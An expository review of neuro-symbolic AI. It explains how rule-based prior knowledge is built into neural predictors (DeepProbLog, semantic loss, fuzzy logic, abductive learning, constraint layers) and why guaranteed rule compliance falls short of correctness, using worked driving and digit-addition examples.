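# Neuro-symbolic AI as a route to reliable systems: what prior-knowledge constraints deliver and where they fall short

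## What neuro-symbolic predictors are and why they are thought reliable

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. One branch builds systems whose predictions comply with rules written in advance, such as that a car must stop at a red light. Many researchers regard this as a promising route to reliable AI systems.

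A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples, so nobody has to describe in words what a pedestrian looks like in the rain, half hidden by a van. But the finished function is hard to inspect. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, also says that learned systems generalize poorly and break under small changes to their input, including changes chosen by an adversary. Rules, by contrast, are something engineers can read, reuse in parts and analyze with verification tools. But they handle uncertainty and raw sensor data badly, and a rule set often turns out to be incomplete when something unanticipated happens. DARPA's example is Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense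 knowledge with millions of concepts and tens of millions of rules, which the agency still judged inadequate for many real-world tasks.

The wish to have both dates back at least to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modeled neural connections with propositional logic. Michel-Delétie and Sarker recount in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* that symbolic methods then dominated AI from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, and that neuro-symbolic research became a distinct field only in the 1990s. The revival of neural networks in the early 2010s gave the field's systems far better perception. In 2018 Robin Manhaeve and colleagues published DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic and is perhaps the best-known system of the kind described next.

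### From image to decision

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a *neuro-symbolic predictor* as a model that works in two steps. First, a neural network called the *concept extractor* takes an input $x$, usually something raw like a photograph, and outputs probabilities over *concepts* $C$, which are named properties such as "pedestrian present". An *inference layer* then derives the *label* $Y$, the final output, from the concepts according to the *prior knowledge* $K$, a set of rules written as a single logical formula over concepts and labels.

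Take a car with a dashboard camera. In a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes, there are three concepts (green light, red light, pedestrian) and one decision, stop or go. The prior knowledge is

$$K = (\text{pedestrian} \lor \text{red light}) \Leftrightarrow \text{stop}.$$

Suppose the extractor looks at an image and assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the inference layer treats the two as independent, the chance that both are absent is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The rule allows the car to go only in that case, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92, and the car stops. The green light has no effect, because the rule does not mention it.

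The design deliberately leaves the pixels to the network and the traffic law to the rule, so neither has to cover both. Methods differ in how strictly the rule binds the output. Some inference layers give a forbidden label zero probability, while other methods only penalize violations during training.

The other standard example is arithmetic. The input is a pair of images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the label is the sum of the digits. The concepts are the two digits, and the prior knowledge is $Y = C_1 + C_2$. A training example might pair an image of a 4 and an image of a 5 with the number 9, without labeling the individual digits. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, so this example narrows the possibilities but doesn't determine the digits. A sum of 0 or 18 does, because only one pair produces each. Over many examples, the extractor has to learn a way of assigning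 digits to images that agrees with all the sums.

Neuro-symbolic predictors are normally trained on labels alone, because annotating concepts, such as every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images, takes a lot of labor. They therefore usually lack *concept supervision*, which means training on examples annotated with the true concepts as well as the labels. Without it, the concepts are latent variables, inferred during training but never checked directly.

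### The argument for reliability

Marconato and colleagues credit neuro-symbolic predictors with four benefits. Predictors perform well on complex raw inputs, as ordinary neural networks do. Their outputs comply with the prior knowledge. Engineers can reuse the concept extractor in other tasks, and users can trace a prediction back to the concepts behind it. Ordinary networks mainly offer the first of these, and the case for reliability rests on the rest. Written out as an argument, it runs:

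1. **Compliance.** Joining the network to the rules makes its outputs comply with the rules, on new inputs as well as on the training data.
2. **Specification.** The rules capture what people want from the system.
3. **Grounding.** The network's concepts mean what the rules assume they mean.
4. **Traceability and reuse.** People can therefore trace each decision to concepts and rules, and can carry the concepts over to other tasks.

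Conclusion: the system stays dependable when conditions change.

Compliance is the premise that researchers can most nearly prove, but on its own it is weaker than it sounds. The technical property is *validity*, which means that the predicted label and concepts together satisfy $K$, whether or not they are true of the world. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road, but the car's extractor predicts no pedestrian and no red light. The inference layer outputs "go" and the car injures the pedestrian, even though the prediction satisfies $K$ and is therefore valid.

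The specification premise can fail even when perception is flawless. The driving rule is an "if and only if", so with no pedestrian and no red light in view, it entails that the car may go. This holds even if a stalled truck blocks the lane, because trucks are not among the rule's concepts. The rule is meant as an illustration and nobody would deploy it, but no written rule can account for hazards outside its vocabulary.

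Grounding is the link between a concept's name in the rules and whatever makes the network output it. In 1990, Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem* in cognitive science, asking how abstract symbols get connected to the things in perception they are supposed to stand for. To the inference layer, "pedestrian" is just a variable and could have any other name. Marconato and colleagues explain why this surprises people. A programmer who writes a logic program for addition might create ten yes-or-no symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. In an ordinary program, those symbols mean what the programmer intends, but a trained network may use the first ten for the right-hand image and the others for the left. The sum is the same either way, so training on sums doesn't penalize the swap. Correct, rule-abiding labels that rest on wrongly grounded concepts are called *reasoning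 shortcuts*.

(Work on language models also uses "grounding" for something looser, namely tying an answer to retrieved documents, citations or tools. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, caution that grounding of that kind does not by itself give symbols their meaning or guarantee that an answer is correct.)

Marconato and colleagues state explicitly that interpretability and reuse both depend on grounding, meaning that each concept responds to what it is named after. If the concept called "red light" actually responds to pedestrians, a trace reading "stopped because of a red light" misleads its reader, even if it records the computation faithfully. Validity does not depend on grounding, so a system can keep its formal guarantee while losing most of the benefits people wanted from it.

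### Three ways conditions can change

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. Three kinds must be distinguished, because the argument for reliability relies on different premises for each.

Sometimes the inputs look different from those in training, as when a car trained on daytime footage drives at night or the digit reader is given unfamiliar handwriting. The same concepts then produce different images, so $p(x \mid c)$ changes. The rules help little here, because "stop for pedestrians" doesn't help a network recognize a pedestrian in the dark, and the inference layer will turn a wrong concept into a wrong label that still satisfies the rules.

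In other cases, familiar concepts combine in new ways. For example, the car was trained on pedestrians and red lights separately and now encounters both at once, or an adder trained on short numbers is given long ones. Here $p(c)$ changes, so combinations that were rare or absent in training become common. Explicit rules can help most under this kind of shift, because a rule covers every combination of its concepts, including those absent from the training data. The rule works on new combinations only if the extractor recognizes each concept separately, without relying on the other concepts that usually appear with it.

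Finally, the rules or the task can change while the world looks the same, which means a new $K$. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an emergency, in which the car may go through a red light as long as no pedestrians are on the street. A designer can write the exception into the rules and keep the old concept extractor, which is an advantage over a plain network, where there is no separate rule to edit. Bad grounding also does the most harm in this case. Mixing up pedestrians and red lights made no difference to the decision under the old rule, but under the new one it can lead the car to drive on when a person is in the street.

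So evidence that a system handles one kind of shift is only weak evidence that it handles others. For example, a system that adds handwritten numbers may work on longer numbers but still fail on a new style of handwriting.

### Who makes the case

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and 15 colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claims. The paper, which grew out of a November 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, argues that neuro-symbolic techniques are crucial to developing "reliable, efficient and, ultimately, trustworthy systems". RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, and the paper places systems on a scale for each. The scale for assurances runs from networks with no built-in requirements, which need outside validation, through systems trained with constraints as soft penalties, to systems that meet their requirements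 by design.

Chiatti and colleagues define neuro-symbolic AI very broadly. They include language models that call external programs, machine learning that builds in physical laws, and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose mathematical proofs are verified by the proof-checking language Lean. This breadth affects how much the successes prove. AlphaProof's guarantee is strong, but the symbols in a formal proof do not have to be extracted from a camera image, so its success supports the compliance premise but provides almost no evidence about grounding. Mättas and colleagues use a narrower definition. They count a method only when symbolic structures with well-defined meanings take a direct part in learning or inference, and they treat other tool use as adjacent. Chiatti and colleagues concede that assurances remain the hardest of the four principles to achieve in industrial products, where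 ad hoc code typically connects the learned parts.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop of the French research organization CNRS, presents a more guarded version. A penalty during training encourages compliance, but the network may still violate a constraint to improve accuracy, and nothing rules out violations on future inputs. An explicit layer that checks, repairs or rejects outputs enforces compliance with a formal specification, the written statement of what the system must or must not do. This guarantee extends to the user's real intentions only if the specification captures them and the symbols carry their specified meanings. Marra and colleagues call neuro-symbolic models interpretable by design if the neural and symbolic components agree on what the symbols mean and the reasoning stays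 within bounded complexity. They also hypothesize that explicit rules and reusable parts could help under changed conditions that present "unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements", and they ask for research into when this holds.

DARPA based a research program, ANSR, on this argument. The solicitation defines a system as trustworthy if it withstands perturbations, including adversarial ones, is supported by an organized body of evidence about safety and risk, and is predictable with respect to some specification. DARPA attributed several weaknesses of machine learning to the fact that it cannot incorporate background knowledge and treats each dataset as unrelated to the rest. The agency hypothesized that hybrid systems would "deliver robust inference, generalize to new situations, and provide evidence for assurance and trust".

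DARPA cited two earlier results as grounds for confidence. In one, an agent learned its policy as a small, verifiable program and did not crash in an environment it had not seen. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a neural network's estimates of where objects stood in a scene, and accuracy was 30 to 40% above the baseline in several cases. These results are encouraging but narrow. DARPA planned a much harder test, in which an autonomous system would survey a dense city while evaluators changed the types of people and vehicles in the scene and how they moved. The target, set in 2022, was a performance drop of less than 5%. That target mostly concerns new combinations and new behavior, and less so changes in the rules.

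In *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), DARPA's announcement of the chosen research teams, program manager Alvaro Velasquez described trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task". But a compliance guarantee covers only what somebody has specified, so some of the trust in such a system has to come from elsewhere. The argument above relies on the specification premise to supply it, without explaining how anyone would do that.

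The program was small by defense standards. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) gives its budget as $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, and attributes the final drop to a budget realignment and, probably, the program nearing its end. The argument still attracts public money elsewhere. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, a November 2026 announcement, describes a project, funded by the US Department of Energy, that connects a neural network to a map of engineering rules. The project is promoted for its traceability, because plant engineers find it hard to act on warnings that come without reasons.

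### What the systematic reviews found

Most research on trustworthiness has also focused on traceability, at least in the one review that counted papers by topic. Michel-Delétie and Sarker searched more than 10,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2021 and 2022 for neuro-symbolic methods with trustworthiness as a central aim, and found 54. Of these, 52 were about interpretability, meaning how far users can understand a system's operation. One addressed fairness, one addressed safety, and none addressed privacy.

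The imbalance is probably real, though the method exaggerates it. Several search terms were variants of "interpretable" and "explainable", but only one was for "safe". More importantly, the reviewers left out papers mainly about robustness, a system's ability to function on inputs unlike its training data, because they could not cleanly separate that work from work on performance in general. The count therefore doesn't measure how much research bears on the argument's conclusion, but it does show that papers advertising trustworthy neuro-symbolic AI in those years were seldom about safety.

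Later reviews are broader but do not repeat the count. *A Comprehensive Review of Neuro-symbolic AI for Robustness, Uncertainty Quantification, and Intervenability* (Acharya, 2026) focuses on robustness. Mättas and colleagues review work from 2020 to mid-2026 and sort the evidence under performance, understandability, reliability and ethics. They extracted 313 entries from 152 papers, each recording a goal, how the neural and symbolic parts connect, and their role in the system. Because they chose the four themes beforehand and let one paper fill several entries, the totals do not measure how the field divides its effort. They also tag each entry by whether the benefit was measured, proved within stated limits, merely claimed or not evaluated.

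That last distinction also matters for interpretability, the best-studied of these properties. Michel-Delétie and Sarker note that researchers usually assess the interpretability of their own systems, and they cite only five papers in their sample that ran user studies. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies of symbolic methods for explaining deep learning, selected from about 50,000 records and covering January 2017 to June 2025. They advise researchers to report, alongside accuracy, how often a system satisfies its constraints and how faithfully its explanations reflect what it computed, and to test high-stakes systems with users or auditors.

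## How prior knowledge is built into a neural network

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numerical parameters in small steps to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how far the output is from the correct answer. Logical rules can't be used directly in this procedure because a rule either holds or fails, and a tiny change to the network usually doesn't affect which. Researchers must either turn the prior knowledge $K$ into a quantity that varies smoothly with the concept probabilities, or keep the reasoning out of the gradient computation and train the network some other way. Their methods also differ in whether $K$ remains part of the system after training, and the compliance premise depends on this.

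### Adding up the combinations

The most direct approach treats the extractor's output as a probability distribution over complete combinations of concepts. Each label then gets the total probability of the combinations that $K$ pairs with it. Marconato and colleagues write this as

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \frac{1}{Z_x} \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \models K\}\; p(c \mid x).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the concepts $c$ and the label $y$ together satisfy $K$, and 0 otherwise. The constant $Z_x$ rescales the results so that the labels' probabilities add up to 1.

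In the driving example, the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. The probabilities of the four combinations are then 0.72 for a red light alone, 0.18 for both, 0.02 for a pedestrian alone and 0.08 for neither. The rule pairs the first three combinations with "stop", so the probability of "stop" is their sum, again 0.92.

Training maximizes the probability of the correct label, or equivalently minimizes its negative logarithm. The loss is $-\ln 0.92 \approx 0.08$ if the true label is "stop", which leaves little to correct, and $-\ln 0.08 \approx 2.53$ if it is "go". The gradient also determines how much each concept is corrected. A small increase in the red-light probability raises the probability of "stop" by 0.8 times as much, while the same increase in the pedestrian probability raises it by only 0.1 times as much, because the car would probably have to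 stop for the light anyway. A "stop" label therefore mostly strengthens "red light", even if the image shows a pedestrian instead, so early guesses tend to reinforce themselves.

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) built this idea into a full programming language. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, by letting neural networks supply some of those probabilities. The digit-addition task then needs only one rule: the sum of images X and Y is Z if X shows one digit, Y shows another, and the two digits add up to Z.

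To answer a query, DeepProbLog first collects every relevant instance of the rules, running the network on each image involved. It rewrites these instances as one propositional formula, compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications, and evaluates the circuit from the bottom up. The same circuit gives the gradient of the answer with respect to each network output, and ordinary backpropagation continues from there through the network, so neither the logic program nor the network needs access to the other's internals.

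The program can also contain numbers that are learned from data. In one example, a player wins if either of two coins lands heads or a ball drawn from an urn is red. DeepProbLog can train the network that recognizes heads and estimate the proportion of red balls at the same time, using only examples labeled as wins or losses.

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to outputs that constrain one another, such as the steps of a path, which must join up. Its layer restricts the network's distribution to combinations of outputs that satisfy the constraint. Suppose a network outputs its own probability of 0.7 for "stop" alongside the 0.9 and the 0.2, and treats all three as independent. Combinations that break the driving rule then have about a third of the total probability. Removing these combinations and rescaling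 the rest raises the probability of "stop" to 0.96. The layer can also represent correlations among outputs and is trained by maximum likelihood, like DeepProbLog.

In both designs, $K$ remains part of the model after training. A label that $K$ rules out has probability exactly zero, so the system never predicts it.

### Turning the rule into a penalty

The *semantic loss* puts the same sum to a different use. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined it for a constraint on a network's yes-or-no outputs:

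$$L(K, p) \propto -\log \sum_{c \models K} \; \prod_{i:\, c_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, c_i = 0} (1 - p_i).$$

If each output $i$ is independently set to 1 with probability $p_i$ and to 0 otherwise, the sum is the probability that the outputs satisfy $K$. For the driving rule with a known label, the semantic loss is the same as before, about 0.08 if the true label is "stop" and about 2.53 if it is "go".

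But here the number is only a training signal. In the version that Marconato and colleagues discuss, one network outputs both the concepts and the label, and developers train it on a combined objective,

$$\text{prediction loss} + \mu \cdot \text{semantic loss},$$

where $\mu$ sets how much the rule counts. After training they can throw $K$ away, together with the circuit that computed the sum. This saves memory and makes predictions fast, since the label comes straight out of the network. It also means that nothing compares the label with the concepts. If the network outputs "red light" and "go" for the same image, the car goes.

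Xu and colleagues proved that their loss formula is the only one, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a short list of axioms. It follows that making a constraint stricter never lowers the loss, and that logically equivalent constraints always have the same loss.

The penalty can also use unlabeled data, because a rule applies to an image whether or not it is labeled. With only 100 labeled handwritten digits, a plain network reached 78.5% accuracy. Adding unlabeled images and the rule "each image belongs to exactly one class" raised this to 98.4%. However, an older penalty that only discourages uncertain predictions reached 96.3%, so most of the gain probably came from pushing the network toward confident answers rather than from the logic itself. The penalty also left many violations on harder constraints. When the task was to find paths through a grid, it raised the share of valid outputs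 from 7% to 70%.

The semantic loss is also less expressive than DeepProbLog. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that the loss handles only propositional logic, in which every statement concerns a fixed yes-or-no variable. DeepProbLog's first-order rules can range over any number of objects.

### Degrees of truth

*Logic Tensor Networks* replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, as *fuzzy logic* does. Each "and", "or" and "not" in $K$ becomes an arithmetic operation, and together they form a function $\mathcal{T}_K$ that scores how well a set of concepts and a label satisfy the rule. Training inserts the true label and minimizes $1 - \mathcal{T}_K$, averaged over the examples. After training, the system takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that scores highest with them, so it still needs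 $K$.

Fuzzy logic comes in several versions, and they score the same "or" differently. With $a = 0.9$ for the red light and $b = 0.2$ for the pedestrian:

| Fuzzy logic | "a or b" | Score | What a "stop" label strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $a + b - ab$ | 0.92 | Both concepts, mainly the red light |
| Gödel | $\max(a, b)$ | 0.9 | The red light only |
| Łukasiewicz | $\min(1, a + b)$ | 1 | Neither |

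Under Łukasiewicz logic, the rule counts as fully satisfied even though neither concept is certain, so it provides no further training signal on this image. Product logic, the default in Logic Tensor Networks, happens to match the exact probability here.

That match depends on how the rule is worded. "Red light or pedestrian" is logically equivalent to "red light, or else a pedestrian and no red light". Product logic scores the second clause of the longer version as 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the whole as 0.9 + 0.02 − 0.018 = 0.902. The exact probability is 0.92 under either wording. The gradients differ much more than the scores do. With the longer wording, a "stop" label produces a gradient on the pedestrian probability that is only a tenth as large. Two engineers who word the same traffic law differently could therefore get networks that learn about pedestrians at different speeds.

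Xu and colleagues tried to build a fuzzy-logic baseline for the rule "exactly one class". One encoding scored every prediction 1, and another scored every prediction within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave a usable signal. Łukasiewicz logic shows how this can happen. If the class probabilities add up to 1, then "at least one class" scores $\min(1, 1) = 1$, and "not both $a$ and $b$" scores $\min(1, 2 - a - b)$, which is also 1. The rule therefore counts as fully satisfied even when all classes are equally likely.

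Marconato and colleagues also point out that for some problems the values that maximize the fuzzy score, and so the values training moves toward, do not correspond to any true-or-false solution of $K$. But fuzzy logic is fast, since it never has to sum over combinations.

### Working backwards from the label

*Abductive learning* leaves the rule in its original true-or-false form. It starts from the correct label and looks for concepts that would explain it:

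$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c'} \; d(\bar{c}, c') \quad \text{subject to} \quad (c', y) \models K.$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the extractor's most probable combination of concepts and $d$ is a distance, such as the number of concepts that differ. The extractor then trains on $\hat{c}$ as if it were a human annotation of the image. In use, the extractor predicts concepts, and a reasoning step uses $K$ to derive the label from them.

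In the driving example, the extractor's best guess is a red light and no pedestrian. If the true label is "go", the only consistent combination is no red light and no pedestrian, so the method removes the red light from the training target. The loss is 2.53, as with the probabilistic layer. If the true label is "stop", the guess is already consistent with the label, so the method uses it as the training target. The loss is then $-\ln(0.9 \times 0.8) \approx 0.33$, and training lowers the pedestrian probability, whereas the probabilistic layer would raise it slightly. If there is a pedestrian as well as a red light, abductive learning therefore trains the network to miss the pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues report that abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks both tend to get stuck more easily in poor solutions. For abductive learning, a plausible cause is that it commits to a single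 explanation.

A 2026 method called EM-NeSy keeps all the explanations and weights them by probability. Given that the label is "stop", the probability of a red light rises to 0.9/0.92 ≈ 0.98 and that of a pedestrian to 0.2/0.92 ≈ 0.22, and the network trains toward those values. Marra and colleagues explain that, with exact inference, this produces the same gradient as differentiating through the reasoning. The method works with any reasoner that can supply the probabilities, and they use it to rebut the common belief that symbolic reasoning must be differentiable for a network to learn from it.

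### Correcting the output

The remaining approach leaves the network's predictions unconstrained and then corrects them. CCN+ (Coherent-by-Construction Network+) does this with a layer that developers add to an existing network. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes the layer's two phases. The compile phase puts the output variables in a fixed order and rewrites each clause of $K$ as an if-then rule whose conclusion concerns a later variable than any in its conditions. The apply phase goes through the variables in that order and adjusts each prediction to fit the rules whose conclusions concern that variable. The final output always satisfies $K$. The adjustments are differentiable, so the network can train with the layer in place. The layer also stays in place when the trained network is used.

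The order determines which part of the output the layer changes. Suppose the network outputs a red light, no pedestrian, and "go". If "stop" comes last in the order, the layer applies "if red light, then stop" and changes the decision to "stop". If "stop" comes first, the same clause becomes "if not stop, then no red light". The layer then removes the red light from the output, which also satisfies the rule, and the car drives on.

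The PiShield package is another tool of the same kind as CCN+. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), its layers guarantee that constraints hold whatever the input.

### Encouraging compliance and enforcing it

The most important difference among these methods is between a penalty, which encourages compliance, and a layer, which enforces it.

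| Method | Loss if the true label is "stop" | Loss if it is "go" | Is $K$ present in use? | Can an output violate $K$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic layer | 0.08 | 2.53 | Yes | No |
| Semantic loss | 0.08, plus prediction loss | 2.53, plus prediction loss | No | Yes |
| Logic Tensor Networks (product) | 0.08 | 0.92 | Yes | Sometimes |
| Abductive learning | 0.33 | 2.53 | Yes | No |
| CCN+ | Depends on the network's own label | Depends on the network's own label | Yes | No |

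A network with zero semantic loss on the training data may still break the rule on a new image, whereas a layer applies the rule to every output.

Logic Tensor Networks fall in between. They use $K$ at inference, but they fix the concepts before choosing the label. Suppose $K$ also states that a traffic light cannot be both red and green. If the extractor's most probable concepts include both, no label can make the combination valid, so the output violates $K$. A probabilistic layer would have given that combination zero weight.

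Marconato and colleagues cite a result that probabilistic layers and the semantic loss have the same effect on the concept extractor if training reaches the optimum, so we cannot conclude that a layer improves the network's own perception.

### What exact reasoning costs

Probabilistic layers and the semantic loss both need the sum over combinations of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. Four combinations matter for the driving rule, but thirty concepts have more than a billion combinations.

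Computer scientists call this sum *weighted model counting*. A "model" here is an assignment of values that makes a formula true, and the count weights each model by its probability. The problem is #P-hard ("sharp-P-hard"), which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method is fast for every formula.

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it can be easy to evaluate the rules on one complete assignment and still very hard to aggregate over all the assignments that lead to a given output. In Sudoku, for example, anyone can check a finished 9×9 grid in a few minutes, but there are $9^{81}$ ways to fill one in, of which about $6.67 \times 10^{21}$ are valid. Easy checking helps with compliance in the narrow sense, because a system can often check its final output against $K$ even where it could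 never compute the probability that $K$ holds. Finding the best valid replacement for an output that fails the check may still be hard.

The standard remedy is *knowledge compilation*, which rewrites a formula so that "and" can become multiplication and "or" can become addition. Translating "red light or pedestrian" directly gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is not a probability. Rewording it as "red light, or else a pedestrian and no red light" gives the correct value, 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92. Addition works because the two alternatives cannot both be true, and multiplication works because the parts joined by "and" share no variables. Product logic gives the wrong value for this wording because it subtracts an overlap that doesn't exist. A compiler rewrites all of $K$ in this form and stores the result as a circuit. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, and developers can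 reuse it at every training step with new probabilities.

Compilation moves much of the computational hardness into the size of the circuit. In *KLay*, Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) report that adding handwritten numbers takes a circuit of 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no existing compiler can produce a circuit of manageable size for 9×9 Sudoku.

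### Faster circuits

Until recently, even logic circuits that fit in memory ran slowly. Neural networks train on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast when applying the same operation to large, regular blocks of numbers. Logic circuits are irregular and sparse, so most systems evaluated them one node at a time, often on an ordinary processor.

KLay sorts the circuit's nodes into layers by height, merges duplicates, and computes each layer in two steps. It fetches the values from the layer below, then adds or multiplies them in groups. Standard software already runs both operations well on GPUs. Maene and colleagues tested KLay on a path-planning task over a 12×12 map from the game Warcraft, whose circuit has 1.1 million nodes. With the node-by-node method, one training pass over 128 examples took about 11.5 seconds on an ordinary processor and nearly 19 seconds on a GPU. KLay took 1.6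 milliseconds on the GPU, less than the 2.8 milliseconds for the neural network's own pass.

On one-digit addition, a round of training fell from 242 seconds in DeepProbLog to 1.3 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from processing many examples at once, which DeepProbLog could not do.

Running on GPUs does not guarantee faster inference, though. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026), a company white paper, describes a logic engine designed for GPUs from the start. Reusing compiled circuits made the engine's training on digit addition 2.74 times faster, but its exact inference was still slower than that of ProbLog2, an established system. Faster evaluation also does not help when the circuit cannot be built.

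### Approximating the sum

DPNL avoids building the full circuit. It assigns values to the concepts one at a time, and after each step a component called an *oracle* checks whether the values so far determine the label. In the driving example, DPNL might begin with the red light. If the light is red, which has probability 0.9, the car must stop whatever else is true, so DPNL adds 0.9 to the probability of "stop" without searching further. It has to consider the pedestrian only in the remaining 0.1, where the light is not red.

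The search can also end early. After that first step, the probability of "stop" must lie between 0.9 and 1, so the midpoint, 0.95, is off by at most 0.05. Approximations that keep only the most probable explanations lack such guaranteed bounds, so their error is unknown.

Valentin and colleagues compared the systems on adding handwritten numbers. With two-digit numbers, both exact DPNL and DeepProbLog reached 91% accuracy, but DPNL needed 0.03 seconds of reasoning per example and DeepProbLog needed 0.48. DeepProbLog ran out of time at three digits. At four digits, exact DPNL reached 83% accuracy but needed 6.1 seconds per example. Stopping early cut this to 0.27 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy.

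At eight digits, only the early-stopping version of DPNL finished, averaging 72% accuracy but varying widely from run to run. A-NeSI, which trains a second neural network to imitate the probabilistic reasoning, reached 70%. It offers no certified bounds but was more than 50 times faster. Its reported accuracy at four digits, with longer training, is also much higher than in this comparison.

Stopping inference too early sharply reduces accuracy. When Valentin and colleagues trained a system to judge whether 4×4 Sudoku grids were valid, accuracy stayed near chance with a limit of 0.06 seconds per example but rose to 82% with a limit of 0.07. On 9×9 grids, exact inference ran out of time. The early-stopping version reached 76%, where guessing would score 50%, which is progress but still far from reliable.

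*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* compares the available shortcuts more systematically. Large rule sets usually break down into small rules. The rules of 9×9 Sudoku, for instance, are 810 statements, each saying that two particular cells differ. A system can approximate each small rule, approximate the result of combining them, or treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. Product fuzzy logic takes the last option throughout. The paper's own method, APRICOT, represents the combined rules as a chain of small matrices and compresses the chain whenever it grows too large. Its estimates of the weighted count were orders of magnitude more accurate than those from multiplying probabilities.

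More accurate estimates improved learning on some tasks but not others. On visual Sudoku, and on a task that asks whether all the objects in a scene differ, the crude approximation trained networks about as well as the accurate one. With either one, the networks recognized close to 99% of concepts correctly. On multi-digit arithmetic, the crude approximation did much worse, and nearly half of its runs failed to train properly. The paper's hypothesis is that the carried digits cause this gap. The carry out of one column has to equal the carry into the next, but treating the columns as independent allows the two to differ, which weakens the signal that reaches the digit images. If this is right, engineers can predict from the structure of their rules whether a crude approximation is likely to suffice.

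The more worrying result for safety is that some heavily compressed 9×9 Sudoku circuits estimated the total number of valid grids well but failed to tell valid grids from invalid ones. An approximate circuit may also assign a small probability to forbidden outputs, so a layer built on one no longer guarantees that outputs satisfy the constraints, which was the reason for using a layer.

One solution is to approximate during training and compute exactly when making predictions. Marra and colleagues observe that a rough signal that takes little computation can be enough for training, whereas certifying an output may require much more. In their example from protein design, researchers replaced the global sum with local calculations to train on proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids, then used an exact solver for the predictions.

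### Why concepts are usually treated as independent

All the calculations above multiplied 0.9 by 0.2 as if the red light and the pedestrian had nothing to do with each other. Many neuro-symbolic predictors build this in. The *independence assumption* states that, once the input is given, the concepts are independent:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(c_i \mid x).$$

(This is separate from treating parts of the rules as independent. DPNL, for example, assumes independent concepts but reasons exactly about the rules.)

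These systems treat concepts as independent mainly because it is convenient. With 30 yes-or-no concepts, an extractor then needs only 30 outputs, while an unrestricted distribution would need more than a billion. Independence also lets the circuits multiply the probabilities of different concepts wherever the formula has an "and". DeepProbLog inherited the assumption from ProbLog, where each probabilistic fact is an independent random event.

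The independence assumption still allows pedestrians to be more common at red lights, because the extractor can output high probabilities for both on the same images. But it excludes any connection between the uncertainties that remain after the system has processed the image. Suppose a red shape in the fog is equally likely to be a traffic light or a person in a red coat, and must be one of the two. The car should stop with probability 1. An extractor that independently assigns each concept a probability of 0.5 gives a 0.25 probability that neither is present, so "stop" gets only 0.75.

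Marra and colleagues argue that neuro-symbolic AI does not require independence, which is a modeling choice. A DeepProbLog programmer can make two concepts depend on a shared cause, such as a single prediction about what the red shape is. Semantic probabilistic layers can represent correlations directly, and a 2025 method models dependencies between concepts with a diffusion process, the technique behind many image generators. These options take more modeling effort or computation, so independence remains a common default, even though it limits how well a model can represent uncertainty about its concepts.

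## What a guarantee of compliance covers

For some designs, the first premise of the argument for reliability, compliance, is a theorem. The theorem establishes validity, however, which is much weaker than correctness. Write $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{y}$ for the concepts and label that a system predicts, and $c^*$ and $y^*$ for the true ones. The prediction is valid if

$$(\hat{c}, \hat{y}) \models K,$$

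and it is correct if $\hat{c} = c^*$ and $\hat{y} = y^*$.

A program can check validity without any information about the road because the first condition does not include the true values, but checking correctness takes someone who knows what was there. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) introduced the term *symbol correctness* for part of what is missing, which is that the symbols a network passes to a reasoning layer match the true ones, which are unknown.

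If the rules are true of the world, the true concepts and label satisfy $K$. Every correct prediction is therefore valid, and an invalid prediction must contain at least one error. A valid prediction may still contain any number of errors.

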